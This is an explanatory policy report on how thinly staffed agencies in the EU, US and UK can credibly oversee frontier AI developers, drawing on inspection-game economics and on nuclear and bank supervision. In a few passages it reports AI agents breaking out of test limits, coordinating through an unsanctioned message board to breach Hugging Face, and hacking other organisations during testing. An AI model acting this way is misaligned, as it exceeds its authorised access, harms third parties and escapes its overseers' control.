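# How thinly staffed agencies can credibly oversee frontier AI developers

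## Who oversees frontier AI developers today, and with how many people?

A frontier AI developer trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can perform many kinds of task). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Adding Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai brings the list to about ten companies, not all of which work at the frontier. An agency that oversees frontier developers therefore has a handful of very large firms to watch, while a workplace inspectorate may have hundreds of thousands of small ones.

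Oversight is everything a public body does to learn how a firm behaves and to make it correct what is wrong. In supervision, one form of oversight, officials follow a named firm continuously, can see its private information and use judgement about when to step in. An inspection is a check by the agency's own staff, on site or remotely, at a given time. In a third-party audit, an organisation outside both the firm and the government does the checking. An information request is a formal demand for documents or answers, with a penalty for refusing or misleading. Oversight is credible when a firm expects the agency to find serious breaches often enough, and penalise them heavily enough, that the firm would not gain from committing one.

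### What an overseer would want to know

Two incidents in summer 2026, both made public by the companies whose models were involved, give a fair idea of the information at stake. In July several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using digital tools) got past the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the British minister for AI, says the agents did this by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. Days later Anthropic announced that its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

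An overseer therefore wants to hear about incidents, among other things, and quickly. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the common pattern to Parliament in September. Operators gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little further involvement, and the agent then acted in ways they had not anticipated. Narayan's statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), included the British government's own testing institute among the bodies that had reported such an incident.

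Test results on what a model can do in areas such as hacking or biology, and on how well its safeguards hold, also matter, but they become outdated quickly. By the British institute's measurements, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

An overseer would also ask about security, above all whether someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. It would also ask how the company uses models it has not released. This is the hardest of these to see from outside, because no customer or independent tester has access to such a model. The Hugging Face break-in shows that a model can do damage before release.

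In the autumn, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic a practical version of the questions on this list. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The companies themselves hold almost all of the information needed to answer these questions.

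### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the 2024 EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. National authorities enforce many of the Act's other rules, but the Commission alone supervises these models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Providers have extra duties for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, either because the models reach a defined level of capability or because the Commission designates them. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

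The office grew during 2026. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page listed more than 125 staff in May. In June, Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* cited a parliamentary reply in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. On 30 July, a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety.

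The total overstates how many people are available for oversight. The two units closest to enforcement have 72 people, half the office, while the other four teams deal with robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI "for societal good". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, put the number who work on enforcement at about 35. The office as a whole has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, added to them by expanding the office's enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office now also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those inside very large online platforms.

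More staff may be coming. The Commission has proposed 38 further posts, by coincidence the present size of the safety team. McNeil, writing on 31 July, described them as an expansion already under way, but Soares reported a day earlier that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. It is safer to count them as planned than as filled. Even with all 38, the two enforcement units would have 110 people. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

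The office's legal powers are much stronger than its headcount. They took effect on 2 August 2026 and form a ladder:

1. Under Article 91 the office can demand documents and information: technical documentation, summaries of training data, reports on a model. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, records.
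2. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, if the documents do not settle the matter or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts issues a formal alert about systemic risk. It may appoint outside experts to do the work, and it can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
3. Under Article 93 it can require corrective measures. The provider may have to comply with a neglected duty or reduce a risk. In the extreme case it must restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.
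4. Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the 3 percent ceiling on fines at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower ceiling, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for a provider that refuses information or access. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 of the Act as adopted puts those refusals under the same 3 percent ceiling as the other breaches. The difference matters for a small agency because, with a lower fine for refusing, a provider could find it cheaper to withhold information than to answer an awkward question.

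Two practical limits apply for now. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The office also prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers only if those dialogues fail, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication.

### The testing institutes in Washington and London

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Office. It does have the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department centre previously called the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity,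 biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre cannot demand documents, order changes or impose fines, and developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule.

CAISSI, the US centre for AI safety, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, gives no headcount in its description of it. The centre still publishes some of its work, although the AP report says it has stopped publishing its research. NIST lists recent work that includes an assessment of a Chinese model released in August and draft guidance on evaluation, open for comment until February 2027. Congress complains more narrowly that reports on how safely certain AI systems perform no longer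 appear. In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

The UK's AI Security Institute is far better equipped. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and it sees leading models before release. The 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, then its parent department, confirms the technical staff figure and adds that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers.

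The institute does all this by agreement with the companies. It is a research organisation inside government and enforces no rules on developers. This arrangement has produced a great deal of testing, but access depends on the companies' goodwill. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, asked the minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in, and what duties existed to report such incidents. The institute's place in government is also unsettled, because Andy Burnham's new administration decided to disband DSIT. Computer Weekly quotes a member of the House of Lords who expected the reorganisation to take twelve months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models".

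### New York and California

In the United States, binding rules written for frontier developers come from the states. New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, register with the state, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk. The reports go to a new office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). DIGIT made its first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, appointing Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Registration was due to open in November, and enforcement starts in January 2027.

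DIGIT collects the reports, but the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) leads enforcement. Attorney General Letitia James announced the unit on 17 November, under Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) gives no staff number for ASSET and describes a broad remit that covers frontier developers as well as consumer privacy, digital scams, chatbots that children use, and intimate images made with AI. The amended RAISE Act limits civil penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

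California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, which gives the state some information about unreleased systems. The law created no specialised inspectorate, and the attorney general enforces it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer under the heaviest duties. StateScoop reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system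 of independent safety audits.

| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Powers over developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145, of whom 34 in compliance and 38 in safety (July 2026) | Part of the Commission's budget | Demand information, evaluate models, require measures, fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| CAISSI (US) | Not stated | $10 million (November 2026) | Tests by voluntary agreement | None |
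| AI Security Institute (UK) | Over 100 technical staff (2025–26) | £66 million (mid-2026) | Tests by voluntary agreement | None |
| DIGIT (New York) | First full-time hire in September 2026 | Part of the state budget | Registers developers, receives incident reports and risk assessments | See ASSET |
| ASSET (New York attorney general) | Head named in November 2026, total not stated | Part of the attorney general's budget | Investigates and enforces the RAISE Act from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
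| Office of Emergency Services and attorney general (California) | No specialised inspectorate | Part of existing agencies' budgets | Receive reports; attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |

### Too few people, too little expertise, too little power

Critics often call all of these bodies under-resourced. The word covers three different problems, and fixing one may not help with the others.

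Agencies with too few people don't have enough hours to do their work. DIGIT is the clearest example: from January, one full-time official and whoever has joined since must read every incident report and quarterly assessment that the registered developers send. The obvious remedy is more money. Proposals to provide it include 38 new posts in Brussels and the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would authorise $100 million a year for the American centre, ten times its present allocation.

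Expertise is the ability to judge whether what a company reports is true. A lawyer can establish that a developer filed its risk assessment on time, but it takes someone who has run such tests to notice that the developer used a weak version of the test or stopped it too early. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The British institute is well ahead in expertise, with more than twice as many technical staff as the EU safety unit has staff in total. Brussels makes up for some of this with help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, an Oxford computer scientist who serves as lead scientific adviser, and the EU's cybersecurity agency. But panel members only advise,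 which gives the EU less capacity than a standing team that has tested thirty models would.

Recruitment and training don't give an agency legal power. The British institute could double its technical staff and still be unable to make a reluctant company open a model for testing. The EU has the strongest powers of any body in the table, but the AI Act generally exempts testing that takes place before a model's release. The July break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test, so it was unclear how the Act could be enforced, according to a summary of *New York Times* reporting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In the United States, a presidential order of December 2025 announced a task force to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. If the task force defeated the RAISE Act in court, New York's oversight office would have very little to enforce.

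## What makes oversight credible when most conduct goes unseen?

An agency with 35 enforcement staff will see very little of a frontier developer's daily conduct, and an agency with one will see even less. Police forces, tax offices and arms inspectors face the same problem, which economists have studied since the 1960s. Their basic answer is that an agency can influence conduct it never sees, as long as the firm expects to lose more from a breach than it gains.

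Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice under risk. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. For a firm that cares only about the average outcome, this becomes a simple comparison. Call the gain from a breach *g*, the penalty *F*, and the probability that the firm ends up paying it *p*. The breach then brings in *g* − *pF* on average, and the penalty deters it when

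*p* × *F* > *g*.

In these terms, oversight is credible only if the firm expects *pF* to exceed *g* for any serious breach. The agency's true detection rate matters only to the extent that it affects that expectation.

### A worked example

Under the EU's 3 percent cap, a firm with an annual turnover of €50 billion would face a maximum fine of €1.5 billion. If the firm would gain €300 million by skipping a costly safeguard, that fine deters the breach only if the firm puts its chance of paying above 20 percent (300/1,500). California's cap of $1 million is less than half a percent of the gain, so the fine would not deter the breach even if the state were certain to catch it.

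This assumes that the firm keeps what it gained. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, analyzes a case in which a state that breaks an arms treaty loses the benefit if inspectors detect the violation. The detection probability must then exceed *g*/(*g* + *F*), which is a little easier to reach.

| Penalty the firm expects | Detection needed if it keeps the gain | Detection needed if it loses the gain |
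|---|---|---|
| €1.5 billion | 20% | 17% |
| €500 million | 60% | 38% |
| $1 million | No rate is enough | 99.7% |

The middle row matters because agencies do not always impose the maximum. Raising the probability also takes more than detecting breaches, because Becker's *p* is the share of offences that end in a conviction. An agency that detects half of all breaches, proves three in five of those and successfully defends two thirds of its fines on appeal has a *p* of 20 percent.

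Becker's theory seems to imply that a small agency could detect few violations and fine heavily for those it finds. Detection is expensive, and wages made up 85 to 90 percent of American police costs at the time. A fine costs society almost nothing beyond its collection, because the money only changes hands. Becker noted that people with judicial experience tended to believe instead that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In the theory, this is true only for offenders who like risk. A 10 percent rise in the fine deters a cautious firm more than a 10 percent rise in the chance of paying it.

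### The inspection game

In Becker's condition, *p* is fixed. In practice, an agency decides whether to inspect, and each side tries to guess what the other will do. At the RAND Corporation, Dresher (1962) analysed an early version of this problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, for an inspector who could make only a fixed number of inspections.

In the simplest version, one firm and one agency each make one decision. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) uses four quantities: the gain *g* from a breach, the fine *F*, the cost *k* of an inspection and the value *r* to the agency of catching a breach. Adding the harm *h* that a breach does to the public gives the following payoffs.

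| | Agency inspects | Agency does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm breaches** | Firm: *g* − *F*; agency: *r* − *k* − *h* | Firm: *g*; agency: −*h* |
| **Firm complies** | Firm: 0; agency: −*k* | Firm: 0; agency: 0 |

The fine for a breach is larger than the firm's gain from it, and catching a breach is worth more to the agency than an inspection costs. Under these conditions, no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the firm complies, the agency saves money by not inspecting. If the agency doesn't inspect, the firm does better to breach. That makes an inspection worthwhile, and the firm then does better to comply again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing course.

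To find it, let the firm breach with probability *s*. Inspecting gains the agency *sr* − *k* compared with not inspecting, which is zero when *s* = *k*/*r*. If the agency inspects with probability *c*, a breach gains the firm *g* − *cF*, which is zero when *c* = *g*/*F*. Suppose an inspection costs the agency *k* = €2 million and a discovery is worth *r* = €20 million to it. With the gain and fine from the worked example, the firm breaches 10 percent of the time and the agency inspects 20 percent.

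If the fine doubles to €3 billion, the inspection rate falls to 10 percent and the breach rate stays the same, because the fine does not appear in *k*/*r*. A heavier fine at first makes the firm more careful, but the agency then finds too little to justify its inspections and cuts them until breaching is worth the risk again. Tsebelis made this argument about police and offenders in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990) and reached the same result with two further models in *Penalty and Crime* (1993). If the argument is right, an agency lowers the breach rate by making inspections cheaper (halving *k* in the example halves the breach rate) or by caring more about what they find.

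Tsebelis's result depends heavily on what the agency wants. Avenhaus models ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. The share of passengers who dodge the fare then equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so a higher fine reduces dodging. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, makes the related objection that Tsebelis's conclusion is misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent.

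Tsebelis's result also fits human behaviour only in part. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play a version of the game for money over 30 rounds. Some could steal from one another, and others could pay to inspect them. A theft brought in 5 points, and the fine for it was either 6 or 25. In equilibrium, the higher fine should have cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent and left thefts at 50 percent. Both fell, and the effect on thefts appeared stronger. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, also found that fines deterred people in an inspection game. Tsebelis's result is therefore less useful as an argument against higher fines than as a reason to watch whether an agency inspects less once it gains the power to fine.

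### Announcing the inspection rate

So far the agency has decided each time whether an inspection is worth the cost. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) instead lets the inspector announce a randomised plan in advance. The other side cannot do the same, because it has promised to obey and cannot openly declare that it will not. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) uses the term "leadership" for the inspector announcing a strategy and committing to it.

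Suppose the agency in the example commits to inspecting 20 percent of the time, or slightly more. The firm can no longer gain by breaching, so it complies. The agency inspects about as often as before, but breaches fall from 10 percent to none. If a breach does €100 million of harm, the expected loss per period falls from €10 million to €0.4 million, the cost of the inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) proves this for all games with the same structure, provided that, at the announced inspection rate, the inspector is better off with compliance than with a breach.

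Credibility therefore also has a more exact meaning, which is that the firm must believe the agency will carry out inspections even when they look like a waste of money. When commitment works, every inspection finds nothing and still costs €2 million, and a finance ministry that has read several years of clean reports may well propose cutting inspections. Von Stengel imagines using a roulette wheel, or another device whose odds the firm can verify, to determine whether an inspection takes place. A law that sets a minimum number of inspections and requires the agency to publish its count afterwards would be a rougher equivalent.

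Recent evidence indicates that the announcement matters. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment with 675 people in which one player could take money meant for the German Red Cross. That player knew the penalty but not the chance of detection, which another player had chosen. When someone had chosen the penalty deliberately, higher penalties went with higher detection rates, but the potential takers' estimates of the chance of detection hardly changed with the penalty. A legislature that raises a fine therefore should not expect firms to infer that inspections have also increased.

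Timing also matters when inspections are few and the firm can count them. Suppose an agency can inspect a firm only once a year, and the firm loses five times as much from a breach the agency catches as it would gain from a successful one. By von Stengel's formulas, the agency should give each of the first three quarters a one-in-nine chance of inspection and the last quarter a two-in-three chance. If the agency announces this plan, the firm complies until it has been inspected, then breaches freely for the rest of the year. In one year out of three, this gives the firm at least one full quarter with no risk of inspection.

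Von Stengel's model assumes that an inspection reveals only a breach in progress. If the firm must keep records of what it did earlier, the unguarded quarter largely disappears. Consistent with this, people in a tax-audit experiment complied more when being caught could lead to checks on earlier years than when it could lead only to checks on later ones (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006, *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*). A duty to keep logs may be worth several inspections to a small agency, if it can trust the logs.

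### Getting more from small fines

In an average year, Connecticut recorded about 800 known pollution violations, imposed penalties in 21 cases and charged $221 on average. Yet firms in the United States seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, which puzzled economists, as Heyes (2000) recounts in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*. Record-keeping may partly explain the apparent compliance, because agencies usually count a firm as compliant until they prove otherwise. A federal audit office estimated in 1979 that only 3 percent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

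In Winston Harrington's 1988 explanation, which does not depend on bad records, the agency sorts firms into two groups. It inspects the first group rarely and fines it lightly, but moves any firm it catches violating the rules into the second, where inspections are frequent and fines are as high as the law allows. A firm in the second group can return to the first by passing an inspection.

Cason and Gangadharan give a numerical example in which the prospect of lighter treatment makes compliance worthwhile when the fine alone would not. Firms in the lenient group face a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in the strict group face a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300. Complying costs 200 per period, but the expected fine in the strict group is only 150, so a firm that looked one period ahead would breach. However, a firm in the strict group that passes an inspection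 has a 90 percent chance of returning to the lenient group. If the firm values each period at 90 percent of the one before, breaching forever costs it 1,500 in total, while complying only when in the strict group costs about 880.

The scheme's drawback is that the firm breaches whenever it is in the lenient group, where it spends 69 percent of its time with these numbers. That is still better than inspecting every firm half the time at the maximum fine, which would produce no compliance at all. An agency might accept that much noncompliance for late paperwork, but hardly for the protection of model weights.

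In the laboratory, the behavior of 114 students shifted in the direction that Harrington's model implies, but far less sharply. With compliance again costing 200, students in the strict group breached 37 percent of the time when passing an inspection gave them a good chance of release, and 49 percent when it gave them a poor chance. The model predicts that they would never breach in the first case and always breach in the second. In the lenient group, students breached about 90 percent of the time.

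With Cason and Gangadharan's numbers, the strict group secures compliance that costs a firm up to about 350, a little over twice the expected fine. New York and California would need far more, because a $1 million cap leaves a gap of several hundred times in the worked example. Moving a firm between groups will not close that gap unless the closer scrutiny is itself very expensive for the firm. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, adds that Harrington's results assume identical firms whose compliance costs the agency knows, and may not hold without those assumptions. A frontier developer keeps figures like the true cost of delaying a model to itself.

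Heyes and Rickman explain the same puzzle differently in *Regulatory dealing*. Suppose a firm has two duties that cost 15 each to meet, and the largest fine for neglecting either is 10. It will neglect both. If the agency agrees to overlook one breach in return for compliance with the other duty, the firm accepts, since 15 is less than the 20 it would otherwise pay in fines. The same deal reduces compliance if the firm would have met both duties anyway.

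### When the calculation fails

All of this assumes that firms estimate their risks fairly well. Becker did not require perfect knowledge, but a large error can undo the deterrent. If the true chance of paying a €1.5 billion fine is 25 percent and the firm believes it is 10 percent, it expects to pay €150 million and goes ahead. Cason and Gangadharan's students made fewer mistakes the further ahead the better option was, but they never switched cleanly at the threshold. An agency that aims for exactly 20 percent should therefore expect many breaches, and needs a margin. The person who skips the safeguard may also not be the one who pays the fine. Heyes points out that fining shareholders works only if they can influence the employees concerned.

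Some possible harms from frontier AI are far larger than any fine. A fine can still deter a deliberate breach if it exceeds the firm's gain, even if it is much smaller than the public's loss. The gap is a serious problem when the penalty comes only after a disaster. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care about damage beyond that point, and a parent company can lower that limit by putting its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. Heyes cites evidence that American companies did this with environmental risks. Regulators can address this by penalising firms for lacking a safeguard, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Even then, a breach rate that would be tolerable for fare-dodging may be far too high for frontier AI.

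Honest mistakes are a separate difficulty. The operators whose agents went astray in the summer of 2026 had not anticipated what the agents would do, so they were not weighing the gain from a breach against a fine. A penalty can still encourage firms to take more care, but it can also discourage them from admitting mistakes. Heyes gives the example of a coastguard that fines oil spills so heavily that tanker captains stop reporting them, which delays the clean-up.

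Agencies also make mistakes, and wrongful penalties weaken the deterrent because a firm may have to pay even if it complies. If an agency wrongly fined 5 percent of compliant firms the full €1.5 billion, the chance of paying after a real breach would have to rise from 20 to 25 percent to keep the same incentive to comply.

Vague rules are probably the most serious problem for a small agency, since they lower *p* even when the agency has seen everything. A duty to reduce a risk to an "acceptable" level leaves plenty of room to argue about whether a test was good enough. William Reilly, an American environmental regulator, said in 1994 that four out of five of his decisions ended up in court. In some of the models Heyes surveys, a higher fine can even increase illegal dumping, because the firm spends more on contesting the case and less on cleaning up. Firms can also spend money to make themselves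 harder to inspect. In Heyes's own model, frequent inspections encourage this and thorough ones discourage it, which suggests that an agency should carry out fewer but more thorough inspections.

### Penalties beyond the fine

The main reply to this pessimism is that a firm stands to lose more than the fine. Becker's *F* covers every kind of punishment, converted into money. If the Commission also ordered the firm in the worked example to withdraw its model, and this cost another €1 billion in sales, the total penalty would be €2.5 billion and the necessary detection rate would fall from 20 to 12 percent. The change is greater where fines are small. If public exposure alone cost the firm €1.5 billion in lost customers, a state with a $1 million cap would need the same 20 percent detection rate as the Commission needs with its fine alone.

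Heyes describes how employees, investors and customers can punish a polluter, and how governments help them by publishing what each firm emits. Whether buyers of AI services would react as strongly to a skipped safeguard is uncertain. They would have to hear about it, understand it and have another supplier to switch to, and finding another supplier may be the hardest part because there are only a handful of frontier developers. An order to withdraw a model may be hard to threaten credibly for a different reason. Harrington observed that "severe but rarely used penalties might seem capricious and unfair", and a regulator may hesitate to switch off a service on which thousands of businesses depend. A firm that expects such hesitation will heavily discount the threatened loss. Limits on a single feature or a delay to the next release would cost the firm less, but it would find them easier to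 believe.

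## How many staff does close supervision of one firm take?

An agency that oversees only a few firms can assign officials to each one permanently instead of sending inspectors occasionally. American nuclear and banking regulators have done this for decades, with very different staffing levels. A nuclear site takes the equivalent of about three full-time people, while each of the largest banks had 15 to 20 people from a single regulator in 2014.

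### Two inspectors at every nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. It placed its first 20 permanent inspectors at power plants in 1978, after a two-year pilot, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The Three Mile Island accident the following year sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors.

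Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors. In an ordinary week they visit the control room, read the operators' logs, walk through parts of the plant, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the company has fixed the problems it recorded. They also hear workers' safety concerns, sometimes inspect at night or at weekends, and give the agency its first assessment when something goes wrong. The NRC had about 150 residents in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. To keep them from growing too close to the company, it discourages them from socialising with plant staff and reassigns them after at most seven years.

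Specialists from regional offices also visit. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, puts the routine programme at about 2,000 hours of direct inspection per site per year, down slightly from 2,165 in 2000. Direct inspection is less than half of the work. NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) gives 5,081 staff hours per site in 2025 for everything related to inspection. RadWaste Monitor reports a conversion of 1,500 hours of inspecting per person per year, which would make this 3.4 people. The true figure may be nearer three, because the 1,500 hours cover only inspecting, and someone who also prepares visits and writes reports works more hours than that in a year.

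King also reports some evidence that inspectors who are at a plant daily find problems that occasional visitors miss. One inspection procedure checks whether a company notices and corrects its own problems. It produced 972 findings, of which 12 ranked above the lowest of the NRC's four grades of seriousness. None of those 12 came from the team that visited every two years. Residents spend far more time at a plant than a visiting team does, which may explain part of the difference, and 12 findings is a small sample.

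In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners nonetheless voted to shrink the programme. King's proposal, which they approved with changes, looked like this:

| Area | Hours per site per year before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem correction, performance data and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
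| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners went further on engineering. They scheduled a 175-hour team inspection every three years instead of every year, which reduces it to an average of about 58 hours a year, according to the NRC. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors.

The case for the cut is that plants have become safer. Events that could have led to an accident fell by about 60 percent over 25 years, and emergency shutdowns roughly halved. King credits better maintenance and equipment, among other things, but the trend cannot show how much the improvement depended on inspectors being there. An agency that inspects less because it finds less also fits the inspection game's prediction that a good record weakens the commitment to inspect that helped produce it. The drawbacks King lists include missed design faults and slower recognition of early signs that a plant is getting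 worse.

The agency itself is shrinking too. It had 2,885 staff on 19 January 2025, according to the NRC's *August Senate EPW Request* (2025). Of these, 112 accepted the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer, including eight resident inspectors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reports in *Nuclear Power* a net loss of about 500 people between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The NRC expects to use the equivalent of 2,453 full-time staff in the 2026 fiscal year, though its budget covers 2,802.

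*Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven resident offices fell below 90 percent of their intended staffing during 2025, an improvement on previous years. Most sites have only two inspectors, so one vacancy halves the daily presence. Resident inspectors make up about one in sixteen of the agency's staff. The rest include the specialists they call on, the lawyers who enforce what they find and the people who license new reactors. Weaver expects the agency's resources to keep shifting from oversight to licensing (*Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*).

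### What the inspectors at Davis-Besse missed

In March 2002, workers at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the coolant. The corrosion had probably gone on for years, and the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant throughout.

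Plant staff recorded rust-coloured deposits on the lid in spring 2000, and filters inside the reactor building kept clogging with rust and boric acid. GAO concluded in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the NRC should have caught the problem. Inspectors knew of several warning signs but did not see how serious they were. The NRC had known for years about boric acid corrosion at other plants, but had not treated it as an urgent danger or prepared its inspectors to look for it. Davis-Besse also had a good reputation, so the regional office was concentrating on plants that seemed to be in more trouble.

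More inspectors with the same training would probably have missed the hole too. Someone supervising an AI developer could fail in much the same way, by reading every safety report the developer writes and not noticing that the tests behind them were too weak to find anything.

The NRC also relied on what the company told it. In 2001, after cracked nozzles turned up at other plants, the agency asked operators to check theirs by the end of the year. NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, but FirstEnergy argued for more time and the agency let the plant run until mid-February 2002. In a 2006 settlement, the company accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier checks.

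The NRC responded by requiring plants to examine their reactor lids regularly, so inspectors now have to infer less from stains and filters. Still, the programme approved in 2026 reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion. King justifies the reduction by citing survey data and the industry's performance, which also looked good in 2001.

### Dedicated teams at the largest banks

Banks are a closer comparison for AI developers, because their risks can change within days and most of the evidence is in documents and data rather than physical equipment. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest and most complex banking groups. Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017) describe the work in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*. Each team member follows only one firm. They read its internal reports, some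 of which arrive daily, regularly meet its managers, and occasionally examine a single subject in depth. They mostly judge whether the bank manages its own risks well, and they check the underlying data when they doubt its account.

These teams were only part of a large bank's supervision. The *New York Times* reported in May 2012 that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, worked inside JPMorgan Chase. None of these 110 people sat in the offices of the investment unit whose trades lost the bank about $6 billion that year.

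In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced plans to cut supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. The plan did not cover the regional Reserve Banks, which employ most of the dedicated teams, so the 2014 figure, though old, is still usable as a rough guide.

### Do more supervisors make a bank safer?

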